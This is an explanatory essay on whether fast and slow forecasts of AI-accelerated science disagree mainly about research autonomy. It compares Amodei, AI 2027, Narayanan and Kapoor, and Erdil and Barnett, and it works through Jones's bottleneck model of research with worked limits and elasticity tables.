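# Do fast and slow forecasts of AI-accelerated science disagree mainly about autonomy?

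## What do fast and slow forecasts of AI-accelerated science say?

Forecasts of AI-accelerated science are predictions of how much artificial intelligence will change the rate at which research yields knowledge, technologies and treatments. In a fast forecast, AI multiplies the pace of science about tenfold or more within years of reaching some stated capability. In a slow forecast, AI increases that pace, or the effects of science on ordinary life, gradually over decades, regardless of how well AI systems score on tests.

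One obvious explanation for the gap is disagreement about research autonomy, the ability of an AI system to carry a research project from question to result without a human choosing or checking the steps. If so, forecasters who expect such systems soon would predict faster science than those who doubt them. Whether this is right depends on what the forecasters have claimed and what their claims cover.

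### Two fast forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a fast forecast for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he predicted "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". The 5-10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people what to do. He thought such a system could come as early as 2026, then set the date aside to ask what would follow.

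Amodei bases his tenfold figure on how biology has advanced. The field makes about one major discovery a year, often a tool or technique such as gene editing with CRISPR, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how many are made, because the same few people often make several of them. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists first came across CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Successful projects also tend to be small and poorly regarded at the start. With far more talented researchers, he argues, the rate of discovery could rise tenfold or more. He is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. He acknowledges that all of this is guesswork. The history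 suggests that talent was scarce in the past, but not that a lack of talent would still be what limits discovery once there were millions of extra researchers.

Amodei lists factors other than intelligence that could limit progress. Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no intelligence could predict them much better than people do now. Human constraints, such as trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments, slow things down further, and physical laws set absolute limits. He therefore rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He expects these factors to hold AI back heavily at first, and expects AI to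 find ways around many of them later, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. So someone can accept that bottlenecks exist and still forecast fast progress, if they expect the bottlenecks to loosen within a few years.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) begins with a different kind of research, the kind that improves AI systems themselves (AI R&D). It describes a scenario, with specific dates, in which a fictional leading company's AI systems take over more and more of its research. It measures the speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time that experiments take. In the scenario the multiplier reaches 4 in March 2027, when AI can do all the coding, 10 in June, and about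 50 in September, when a single copy of the newest system is better at AI research than any human. The company then runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, but algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster because there is not enough compute (computing power) to test all their ideas.

These multipliers describe progress in AI algorithms, not in fields such as cancer biology. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more compute accounts for the rest. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, but that also requires AI research to produce systems capable enough to speed up everything else. Amodei relies much less on AI research having this effect. In a footnote to his essay, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help to build still more powerful AI, but that factors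 other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect, and that those factors matter most for the speed of science outside AI.

### Three slow views

The best-known statement of the slow side is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it also counts as "normal", and expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. It separates invention, which produces new methods and capabilities, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which individuals and firms adopt the products and then organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on it (innovation) and the tool's mass adoption by law firms (diffusion). Different things limit the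 speed of each stage. Products need to be reliable as well as capable, and adoption depends on how fast people change their habits. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay published by Second Thoughts, cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Organisations and institutions can take longer still, and American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Narayanan argued in slides for the World Bank that slow adoption also slows innovation, because AI now has to learn by doing.

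Some economists study bottlenecks in research, which are steps that limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can perform, how well it performs them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. He opens with a passage from Amodei's essay about the "marginal returns to intelligence", so both are addressing the same question, but Jones's answer is more conditional. With bottlenecks as strong as those he reports for the median scientific field, AI has to take over about half of the research tasks that humans now do before a tenfold gain is possible, however intelligent the AI is. He thinks pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is thinking, could speed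 up enormously. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, puts more weight on human imperfections and on present institutions and laws. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe the economics profession as far from a consensus on how AI will affect growth.

A third reason for caution is that ideas may become harder to find as a field advances. Jones captures this with one parameter, φ (phi), which relates the pace of progress to the level already reached. If φ is 1, a given research effort keeps producing the same percentage growth forever. If φ is 0, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once the level has doubled. He cites work by Bloom and colleagues from 2020 as evidence that φ is below 1 both for economic growth and for Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A surge in AI capability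 would then give a larger boost at the start than it could sustain, though the first few years could still be spectacular. The fast side also accepts a version of this argument. *AI 2027* calculates that if human researchers would run into hard limits after 5 to 10 years, AI working 100 times faster would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

### Autonomy is not the same as task coverage

The bottleneck argument depends on task coverage, which is the share of all research tasks, including physical ones, that AI and the machines it directs can perform. A system could be fully autonomous and still have low coverage, though the two are easy to confuse.

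Jones uses the search for a cancer drug to show how varied research tasks are. A team identifies a mutation that drives the cancer and works out the structure and function of the protein it affects. This may require cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. The team then looks for a compound that disrupts the protein's role in the disease with few side effects, and tests it in cells, in animals and finally in people. An AI system would have complete research autonomy if it picked the mutation, designed the compound, ordered every experiment, read the results and decided what to do next, with no human checking its choices. But if technicians still prepared the samples and handled the mice, the project could move no faster than their work and the animal tests.

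Coverage can also be high while autonomy is low. For example, robots might do nearly all of a laboratory's bench work while a scientist approves each experiment.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI specifies that the system is autonomous but largely leaves open what share of research tasks it would perform. The system can control laboratory robots where they exist, and elsewhere it would direct people much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Amodei counts this as AI speeding up the whole research process. In Jones's accounting, the work these people do is still labour that AI has not replaced, and if more than half of human research tasks are like that, powerful AI does not deliver a tenfold gain in a field with typical bottlenecks. Amodei and Jones could therefore agree on everything the AI system can do and still disagree about how much it would speed up research that needs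 people in the laboratory.

### When, how much faster, and faster at what

A forecast depends on when the forecaster expects autonomy to arrive, how much they expect science to speed up afterwards, and which outcome they count. Treating it as a single number also causes confusion, and the fast and slow positions look less directly opposed when these three are compared separately.

| Position | When the clock starts | Change in pace | Outcome counted |
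|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | When powerful AI arrives | About tenfold | Progress in biology and medicine, cures included |
| *AI 2027* | When AI can do all coding (March 2027 in the scenario) | 4 times, rising to 50 times within six months | Progress on AI algorithms |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No single threshold | Gradual, over decades | Economic and social effects |
| Jones | No date; the share of tasks matters | From slight to very large, depending on the field | Any outcome, from one protein's structure to national productivity |

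Since then, the fast forecasters have mostly discussed when powerful AI will arrive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He added that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next systems. The *AI 2027* team moved toward later dates. A note from November 2025 says that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later, with Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder at 2030. Scott Alexander, another co-author, had already suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland recalled on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026) that the overall timeline had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's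 median when they began writing. A later date for the superhuman coder is a real change of forecast, but it leaves open how fast research would go once the coder exists.

Forecasts can appear to agree or disagree because they predict different outcomes. An AI system might multiply the number of papers tenfold and the number of important discoveries threefold, yet leave the number of approved treatments unchanged for years while trials run. Economic growth would come later still, because people have to use a discovery before it raises output. In a single argument, Amodei goes from the rate of major discoveries to biological progress as a whole, and then to the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about the later outcomes, so a tenfold rise in discoveries over ten years would not refute it, but the elimination of most cancer in that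 time would. Economists who forecast growth add further steps. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), their sharpest disputes are about the share of tasks that AI affects, adoption, and the complementary investment that firms have to make, none of which is a question of autonomy.

### A test for the main disagreement

Autonomy is the crux between two forecasters if agreeing on it would remove most of their wider disagreement. To test this, one can hold autonomy fixed and see whether their forecasts converge. Suppose one forecaster expects biology in the 2030s to run at ten times its present pace, and another expects 1.2 times. Both then assume that AI systems able to run whole research projects alone will exist in 2028. If the second forecaster's estimate rises to eight times, they disagreed mostly about autonomy. If it rises only to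 1.5 times, they disagreed mostly about something else, and the next step is to fix task coverage, or the length of clinical trials, and compare their forecasts again.

The assumption needs careful wording. If the imagined AI has robots for every bench task, it has high coverage as well as autonomy, so if the forecasters agreed, their agreement could be due to either one. Both forecasters must also be measuring the same outcome.

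Two accounts of the slow forecast imply conflicting results for the test. Second Thoughts interprets the forecast as resting mostly on the expectations that AI will not quickly become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and that people will choose to keep humans in the loop. Both concern autonomy, so if that interpretation is right, granting AI autonomy should close most of the gap between the fast and slow forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own slow forecast differently. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that self-improving AI systems would still face limits outside the technology. If they are right about what drives their forecast, granting autonomy should change it very little.

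## Do the forecasters agree once autonomous AI researchers are assumed?

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points on which members of the two best-known camps agree. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor. Two of their points look like a result of the crux test. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

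Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In the article, strong AGI means AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. These systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

### A shared threshold

Both points follow from the same account of automation. While AI can do only some of the tasks in a process, people whose tasks it takes over move to the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck. Strong AGI would end this pattern because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

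On this account, the two sides agree about what strong AGI would lead to and disagree only about when it will arrive. Kokotajlo's median forecast is 2030, Larsen's is 2033 and Lifland's is 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

But the condition they agreed on includes much more than research autonomy. It assumes strong AGI, which is also reliable, cheap and able to do nearly every kind of work, and it assumes that people have already deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the delay to come from deployment, so someone who thinks hospitals and regulators will take decades to adopt AI can accept the point without changing their mind. The two sides also agreed only that the result would not be "normal", which could mean science running at three times its present pace or at fifty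 times.

The forecasters agree only loosely even about the period before strong AGI. In a footnote in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team says AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if AI takes a long time to get from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs. This fits their scenario, in which AI research already runs at four times its usual speed once AI can do all the coding.

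### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Narayanan and Kapoor describe strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. They do not think a company could develop it in a laboratory, for instance by scaling up language models. They think it would need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They conclude in Asterisk that if strong AGI arrived and spread within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. If it came more gradually, their framework could still help during the transition, though they think the eventual outcome is too far off to foresee.

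Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to take longer than faster forecasters do because they think it depends on slow real-world feedback. The underlying disagreement is about feedback, and the later date follows from it. If strong AGI arrived early, they would conclude that feedback is faster or less necessary than they had thought, and they would then expect faster progress in general, as they concede.

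The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know what to expect, because strong AGI in 2030 would bring the two forecasts closer together whatever the reason. It matters more for finding the source of the disagreement, since forecasters who debated only dates would never discuss feedback.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede less about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they write that this would not lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They think the field is nowhere near self-improvement, but they say their view does not depend on this. In their original essay, they went further and claimed that the argument for slow impact would hold "even if progress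 in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

Some of the limits they describe apply directly to science. In the essay they argued that much new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy, and that the social cost of these experiments sets hard limits on how fast anyone can learn. In the guide they add that AI's productivity gains can go into competition between researchers without producing much of value to society. This could happen if, for example, every laboratory used AI to write more grant applications for the same pool of money. They also believe that many limits on AI should stay outside the technology, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Forecasters could therefore agree on what AI can do and still disagree about whether those limits should stay.

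The AI as Normal Technology guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. Elsewhere it says that if the thesis is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. The guide gives no probabilities, but invented ones show why this matters for the crux test. Suppose science had a 95% chance of running at 1.5 times its present pace and a 5% chance of running at ten times. The average forecast would be about 1.9 times. If self-improvement raised the chance of the tenfold outcome to 30%, the average would rise to about 4 times, but the most likely outcome would still be 1.5 times, so whether the forecast had moved toward the fast side would depend on which of the two was compared.

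A forecaster can also expect AI research to speed up a great deal without expecting much visible change at first. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, describes a scenario in which automated AI research dramatically accelerates AI capabilities but most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice, especially early on. The essay treats this as the bearish scenario, then considers a more dramatic one. In the bearish scenario, the *AI 2027* team would be right about AI R&D, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right, for a time, about its effects on everyone else.

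### The AI Futures reply

The *AI 2027* team had already answered the normal-technology essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by their organisation, the AI Futures Project. They predict that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI cannot do will be irrelevant to the resulting models. They call self-improvement the key point of disagreement and complain that the essay treats it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their guide that the team mostly talks past them, because the cruxes it identifies are not the ones they would choose.

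Whether AI will improve itself therefore seems to decide the forecast for only one side. If the *AI 2027* team came to believe that AI would never automate its own research or reach strong AGI, they would have little reason to reject the slow forecast, since they already accept that weaker AI is a normal technology. If Narayanan and Kapoor came to believe that self-improvement was coming, their forecast would change less, because they would still expect the external limits to hold.

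The reply also addresses those limits, starting with slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or need an insurance payout. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cited a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They concluded that safety concerns slow adoption wherever errors have serious consequences.

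The AI Futures Project writers answer that these examples come from the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine the pace. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures cover different uses, so they do not conflict, but neither shows how much AI has changed patients' treatment.

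The more important part of the reply is that the *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, starting with the companies. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop them from automating their research. According to the reply, once they have superintelligence, they can use it against the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

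The first half of this argument is strong for AI R&D, because the company that builds the AI also uses it. It does not carry over easily to medicine, because a new drug needs laboratories, trial volunteers, regulators and hospitals, and the slowest of these sets the pace, however bold the others are. The AI Futures Project writers accept that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but they expect AI's intellectual and bureaucratic help to overcome them. That expectation depends on how capable they think superintelligence will be, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

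Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks in which AI could surpass people as completely as it has in chess. In many others, they argue, trained people are already close to the best performance possible. The reply argues that there is no reason to treat human performance as the limit, since outstanding people keep beating records that once looked final. It adds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so an AI system that needs far more experience could improve by learning more from each example. Forecasters could agree on when autonomous AI researchers will arrive and still disagree about how good they can become, because an AI researcher could be autonomous whether it matched the best scientists or greatly exceeded them.

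### Amodei assumes autonomy and stops near tenfold

The two fast forecasts also differ from each other once autonomy is assumed. Powerful AI is autonomous by definition, yet Amodei's main prediction for biology is about a tenfold speedup. He thinks a hundredfold speedup might be possible, but only over a long enough period. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

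Both of these would require an average pace at least 100 times the present one, so the pace alone cannot be his objection. The obstacle is the one-year limit, because adding researchers allows more projects to run in parallel but does not make each sequence of experiments much shorter. Suppose a discovery needs three rounds of experiments, each lasting two years and building on the last. Even a million AI researchers could not make it within a year, because the first round would still be running. In ten years they could finish all three rounds and run hundreds of similar projects at the same time.

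Amodei's caution is partly about society too. In a footnote for readers who may find his predictions tame, he writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. He also expects mind uploading (recreating a human brain in software) to remain out of reach for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. The *AI 2027* team, by contrast, say that superintelligence, nanofactories (which would build objects at the scale of molecules) and Dyson swarms (vast numbers of solar collectors orbiting a star) could happen within the next decade. They and Amodei could agree on the year AI becomes autonomous and still disagree widely about what happens in the decade after it.

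Some readers of Amodei's essay thought he was far too cautious. In an online discussion, one commenter objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why. If AI could beat top human experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible, this commenter expected energy production to be more than ten billion times higher by 2035. Another doubted that anyone could be confident that a given bottleneck was unavoidable when AI would be putting in many times more intellectual work than civilisation has spent on any topic. A third suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, even without nanotechnology.

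Amodei partly answers the first objection in his footnote on self-improvement, where he says he expects factors other than intelligence to limit what smarter AI can add. The critics reply that much smarter AI would also be better at removing those factors. Neither side calculates how quickly AI would remove them, and the ten-billion-fold figure is one person's guess.

An Anthropic employee was more measured. Assuming powerful AI is built in roughly the current way, the employee put the chance of things like nanotechnology and Dyson spheres appearing within Amodei's 5 to 10 years at roughly 30 to 40%. Otherwise, the employee thought the essay described a good but plausible outcome. So even someone at Amodei's own company could accept his assumption of autonomy and still see a substantial chance of change far beyond his forecast.

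### Fast growth that research does not lead

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect AI to transform the economy, but they think research will play a minor part. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI able to do most human work could raise economic growth to perhaps ten times its present rate or higher. People would reinvest the larger output, and productivity would rise further as firms learned from experience. They expect that automating all of R&D and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which would be huge by historical standards but much less than they expect from automating everything.

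They base this on how much R&D contributes today. Of the roughly 1.9% a year by which US labour productivity grew from 1988 to 2022, they attribute about 0.2 percentage points to private R&D and a similar amount to public R&D, or about a fifth in total. Investment in machines, buildings and other capital explains around half, and better management and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. Businesses and governments also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so automating all labour would affect a far larger part of the economy than automating R&D alone.

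Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the data may understate the benefits of research, which are hard to measure because they often go to people who did not pay for it. To allow for this, they try assuming that R&D causes all the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Even under this assumption, which favours research, a 1% increase in R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour. These figures are about economic output, so they do not rule out a tenfold rise in the pace of discovery.

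Their second argument is about the order in which AI will automate jobs. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks medical scientists perform require nothing more than abstract reasoning, including only one of the five most important. Most of the others involve work such as preparing tissue samples, using specialised equipment or coordinating with other people. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. The classification is their own, and some of the tasks they excluded, such as planning and directing studies, would be easy for powerful AI as Amodei defines it. The list is therefore better evidence that reasoning alone is not enough to automate science than that an autonomous AI scientist would arrive late.

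Amodei imagines millions of brilliant AI researchers arriving in a world whose laboratories and factories are much like today's. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over research completely only when it can also do most other work, including the physical work on which research depends. If they are right, assuming autonomous AI researchers also means assuming AI that can do most other work. Even then, they expect science to speed up mainly because AI has automated the work around it, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. They expect the transition to take several years or even decades. They doubt that AI companies could get there much sooner by automating AI research first, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably limit how much AI could speed up its own development.

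The forecasts below of what happens after AI becomes autonomous still range from gradual change to growth of many orders of magnitude, and the forecasters disagree about what will limit the pace.

| Position | When autonomy comes | Expected speedup once it has come | Main remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* team | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI | About 50 times for AI algorithms in the scenario, then radical change across the world | Computing power to test ideas |
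| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not soon | Gradual effects even if AI improves itself; "not normal" if strong AGI is deployed within a decade | Real-world feedback, deployment and adoption |
| Amodei | Possibly as early as 2026, possibly much later | About tenfold in biology, with more than that possible | Experiments that take time and depend on earlier results |
| Amodei's bolder critics | 2027 in one commenter's example | Far more than tenfold | No lasting limit near Amodei's figure, unless people choose to slow down |
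| Erdil and Barnett | After AI has automated many other jobs | Economic growth perhaps ten times faster or more, mostly from work outside research | Computing power, experiments and physical work |

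## How much faster would research go if AI did most of the work but not all?

Most of the limits in that table affect only some parts of research. How much such a limit slows research overall depends on how large the affected part is and how far better work elsewhere can make up for it. Benjamin Jones quantifies both in his model of AI in research.

### How the model works

In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among its research tasks to make as much progress as it can. People can do every task and machines can do some, so the laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and statistical software as well as AI. The gain depends on the machines' share of tasks, their productivity, and a quantity θ (theta), which sets how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

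θ does this by determining which kind of average to take. If θ is 1, progress depends on the ordinary average, so great strength at one task makes up for weakness at another, as it does in an exam. If θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic average. To find it, one averages the reciprocals (1 divided by each number) and takes the reciprocal of the result. For two tasks done at rates of 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 5 and the harmonic average is 1.8. If the second rate rises to infinity, the ordinary average does too, but the harmonic average only reaches 2. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, put it as "Bottlenecks kill infinities". Lower values of θ mean stronger bottlenecks, and at minus infinity only the slowest task counts.

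The harmonic average also appears in computing, in Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a program when extra processors can help with only part of it. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the formula as:

Speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

P is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, and N is the number of processors. If nine hours of a ten-hour program can run in parallel, a thousand processors cut those nine hours to about half a minute. The remaining hour stays the same, so no number of processors can make the program more than ten times faster.

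Economists usually describe bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. In Jones's model it equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose AI makes data analysis 100 times cheaper relative to experiments. At that elasticity, a laboratory that spends its money well would do only ten times as much analysis per experiment, because extra analysis is of limited use without more data. The ratio of its spending on analysis to its spending on experiments would fall to a tenth of what it was. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, however plentiful the other is.

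### Infinite intelligence with limited coverage

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD data, so Jones gives machines the other third in his main examples, with θ at −1. A 1% improvement in the machines then speeds up progress by about a third of 1%. The benefit shrinks as the machines improve, because they take up a shrinking share of the budget. Machines 100 times as productive as today's would roughly double the rate of progress, and infinitely productive ones would raise it to only 2.25 times today's rate.

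Even that figure is optimistic, because it requires microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators to become infinitely productive along with the AI. If AI performs half of the machine tasks and the other machines don't improve, the limit falls to 1.44 times. Jones points out that a gain of this size would still matter enormously over time. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years.

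Letting machines take over human tasks raises the limit much further. The figures below assume machines become infinitely productive at both their old and new tasks. The 50% figure follows from Jones's formula, and Jones gives the others.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Highest possible rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times today's |
| 25% | 4 times |
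| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speedup requires machines to take over more than about 53% of human tasks. At 53%, they would have to be infinitely productive, but the requirement falls quickly as the share rises. At 60%, they need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and at 80%, about 10 times.

Automating more research tasks speeds up progress only a little if the machines are not much better than people. In another of Jones's examples, machines already do half of all research tasks and then take over the rest, still getting four times as much done per dollar, on average, as people would. Progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. An AI system with robots that could run whole projects alone would barely change the pace of research if it cost almost as much as the team it replaced.

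### Why the limit is 1/f²

Suppose a share f of spending goes to tasks that do not improve, and all other tasks become infinitely productive. If θ is −1, progress can rise to at most 1/f² times its present rate. All the limits for infinitely productive machines follow from this rule. For example, if machines take over 25% of human tasks, the remaining 75% account for half of all spending (75% of the two-thirds spent on human tasks), so the limit is 4 times the present rate.

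The square comes from two separate gains. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on experiments and half on designing and analysing them, and AI then does all the design and analysis perfectly and for free. First, the laboratory learns more from each experiment. When θ is −1 and a laboratory spends its money well, a task's share of the budget equals its share of everything that holds progress back. Removing half of what holds progress back doubles the rate of progress, as in Amdahl's law. Second, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments with the money it used to spend on design and analysis. Each gain multiplies the rate by 1/f, which is 2 here, so together they multiply it by 4.

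This is twice the figure in Jones's talk, where he assumed a researcher was infinitely good at half of all tasks and got a harmonic average of 2. He left out the second gain, which comes from putting the freed resources into the remaining tasks.

The rule gives very different limits for different fields. If AI cannot improve hands-on work and equipment, the limit is a fourfold speedup when they take half of a field's spending and a 400-fold speedup when they take 5%. These shares are invented, but they reflect Jones's contrast between fields such as drug development, where experiments are a large part of the work, and fields such as software design. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the tasks that do not improve take less than about 32% of spending.

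Tasks should be weighted by what they cost, because counting them can mislead. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks, such as forming hypotheses, analysing data and preparing manuscripts. Only one, carrying out experiments, is physical. In Erdil and Barnett's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists, only six needed nothing but abstract reasoning. Suppose each task on a list is an equal share of human work, and AI becomes infinitely good at the ones that need only thinking. If machines account for a third of spending, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 180 for the first list and about 7 for the second. The two lists describe similar work, and much of the difference comes from how finely they divide it.

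Jones suggests measuring coverage with benchmarks that split real projects into small steps. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in the original 2025 study could do 21% of them. A benchmark like this could also record the resources people and machines use for each step, which the model needs. It would still provide little information about fields where much of the work happens at a laboratory bench.

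### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The limits also depend on θ, and the evidence that θ is near −1 is indirect. It comes mainly from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who found that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they studied and about −1 in the median field.

Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ from differences among the people who did the research. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, but the two cases could differ. A weak team member may hold back a project because everyone relies on that person's part. A shortage of mice might hold back a laboratory with unlimited analysis less, because better analysis might show which experiments it could skip. But some experiments have no substitute, and for those θ would be lower than −1.

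Jones also argues from history. Computers can now do in seconds a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have advanced nearly that fast. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, yet astronomers still struggle with dark matter and biologists with many diseases. He said in the talk that computers became about 10^17 times as productive over five decades, while productivity in the overall economy roughly tripled.

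These examples are good evidence that a huge improvement in a few tasks doesn't necessarily speed up a whole field. They are weaker evidence for a particular value of θ because, as Jones concedes, progress in a field like economics is hard to measure. If ideas were also getting harder to find, better tools might have had large effects that only kept progress from slowing. Small differences in θ also matter. If θ is −1, machines would have to take over 53% of human tasks before a tenfold speedup became possible, but if θ is −0.5, they would have to take over only about 30%.

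Other models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at broadly similar values, from 0.5 to 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper itself uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But the models base these values on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, so the values are not an independent measurement of research. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that their estimate of the elasticity between researchers and compute depends heavily on how they model the work.

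The table below applies this range to the two invented fields. It uses the general form of the rule, in which the limit is 1/f raised to the power 1/(1 − elasticity). The last column shows the largest share of spending that can go to unimproved tasks while still allowing a tenfold speedup.

| Elasticity of substitution | Limit if half of spending does not improve | Limit if 5% does not improve | Largest unimproved share that allows a tenfold speedup |
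|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 20 times | 10% |
| 0.5 (Jones) | 4 times | 400 times | 32% |
| 0.61 | 6 times | About 2,200 times | 41% |
| 0.67 | 8 times | About 8,000 times | 46% |
| 0.83 | 59 times | About 45 million times | 68% |

A tenfold speedup is possible in the computational field at every elasticity in the table, while in the laboratory field it is possible at 0.83 but not at 0.67 or below. The very large numbers mean only that this kind of bottleneck would no longer be what limits progress, and they are not forecasts.

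### Money is not calendar time

Jones assumes that prices and wages stay the same, which he thinks is a reasonable start because research is only about 3% of the economy. The second of the two gains relies on this assumption because it comes from buying more of whatever is scarce. If every laboratory tried to hire technicians and buy animals at once, prices would rise. If the supply could not grow at all, the limit for the laboratory field would fall from 4 back to 2. Progress in the model is also proportional to the budget, so doubling a society's research spending would double all of these figures if prices stayed the same.

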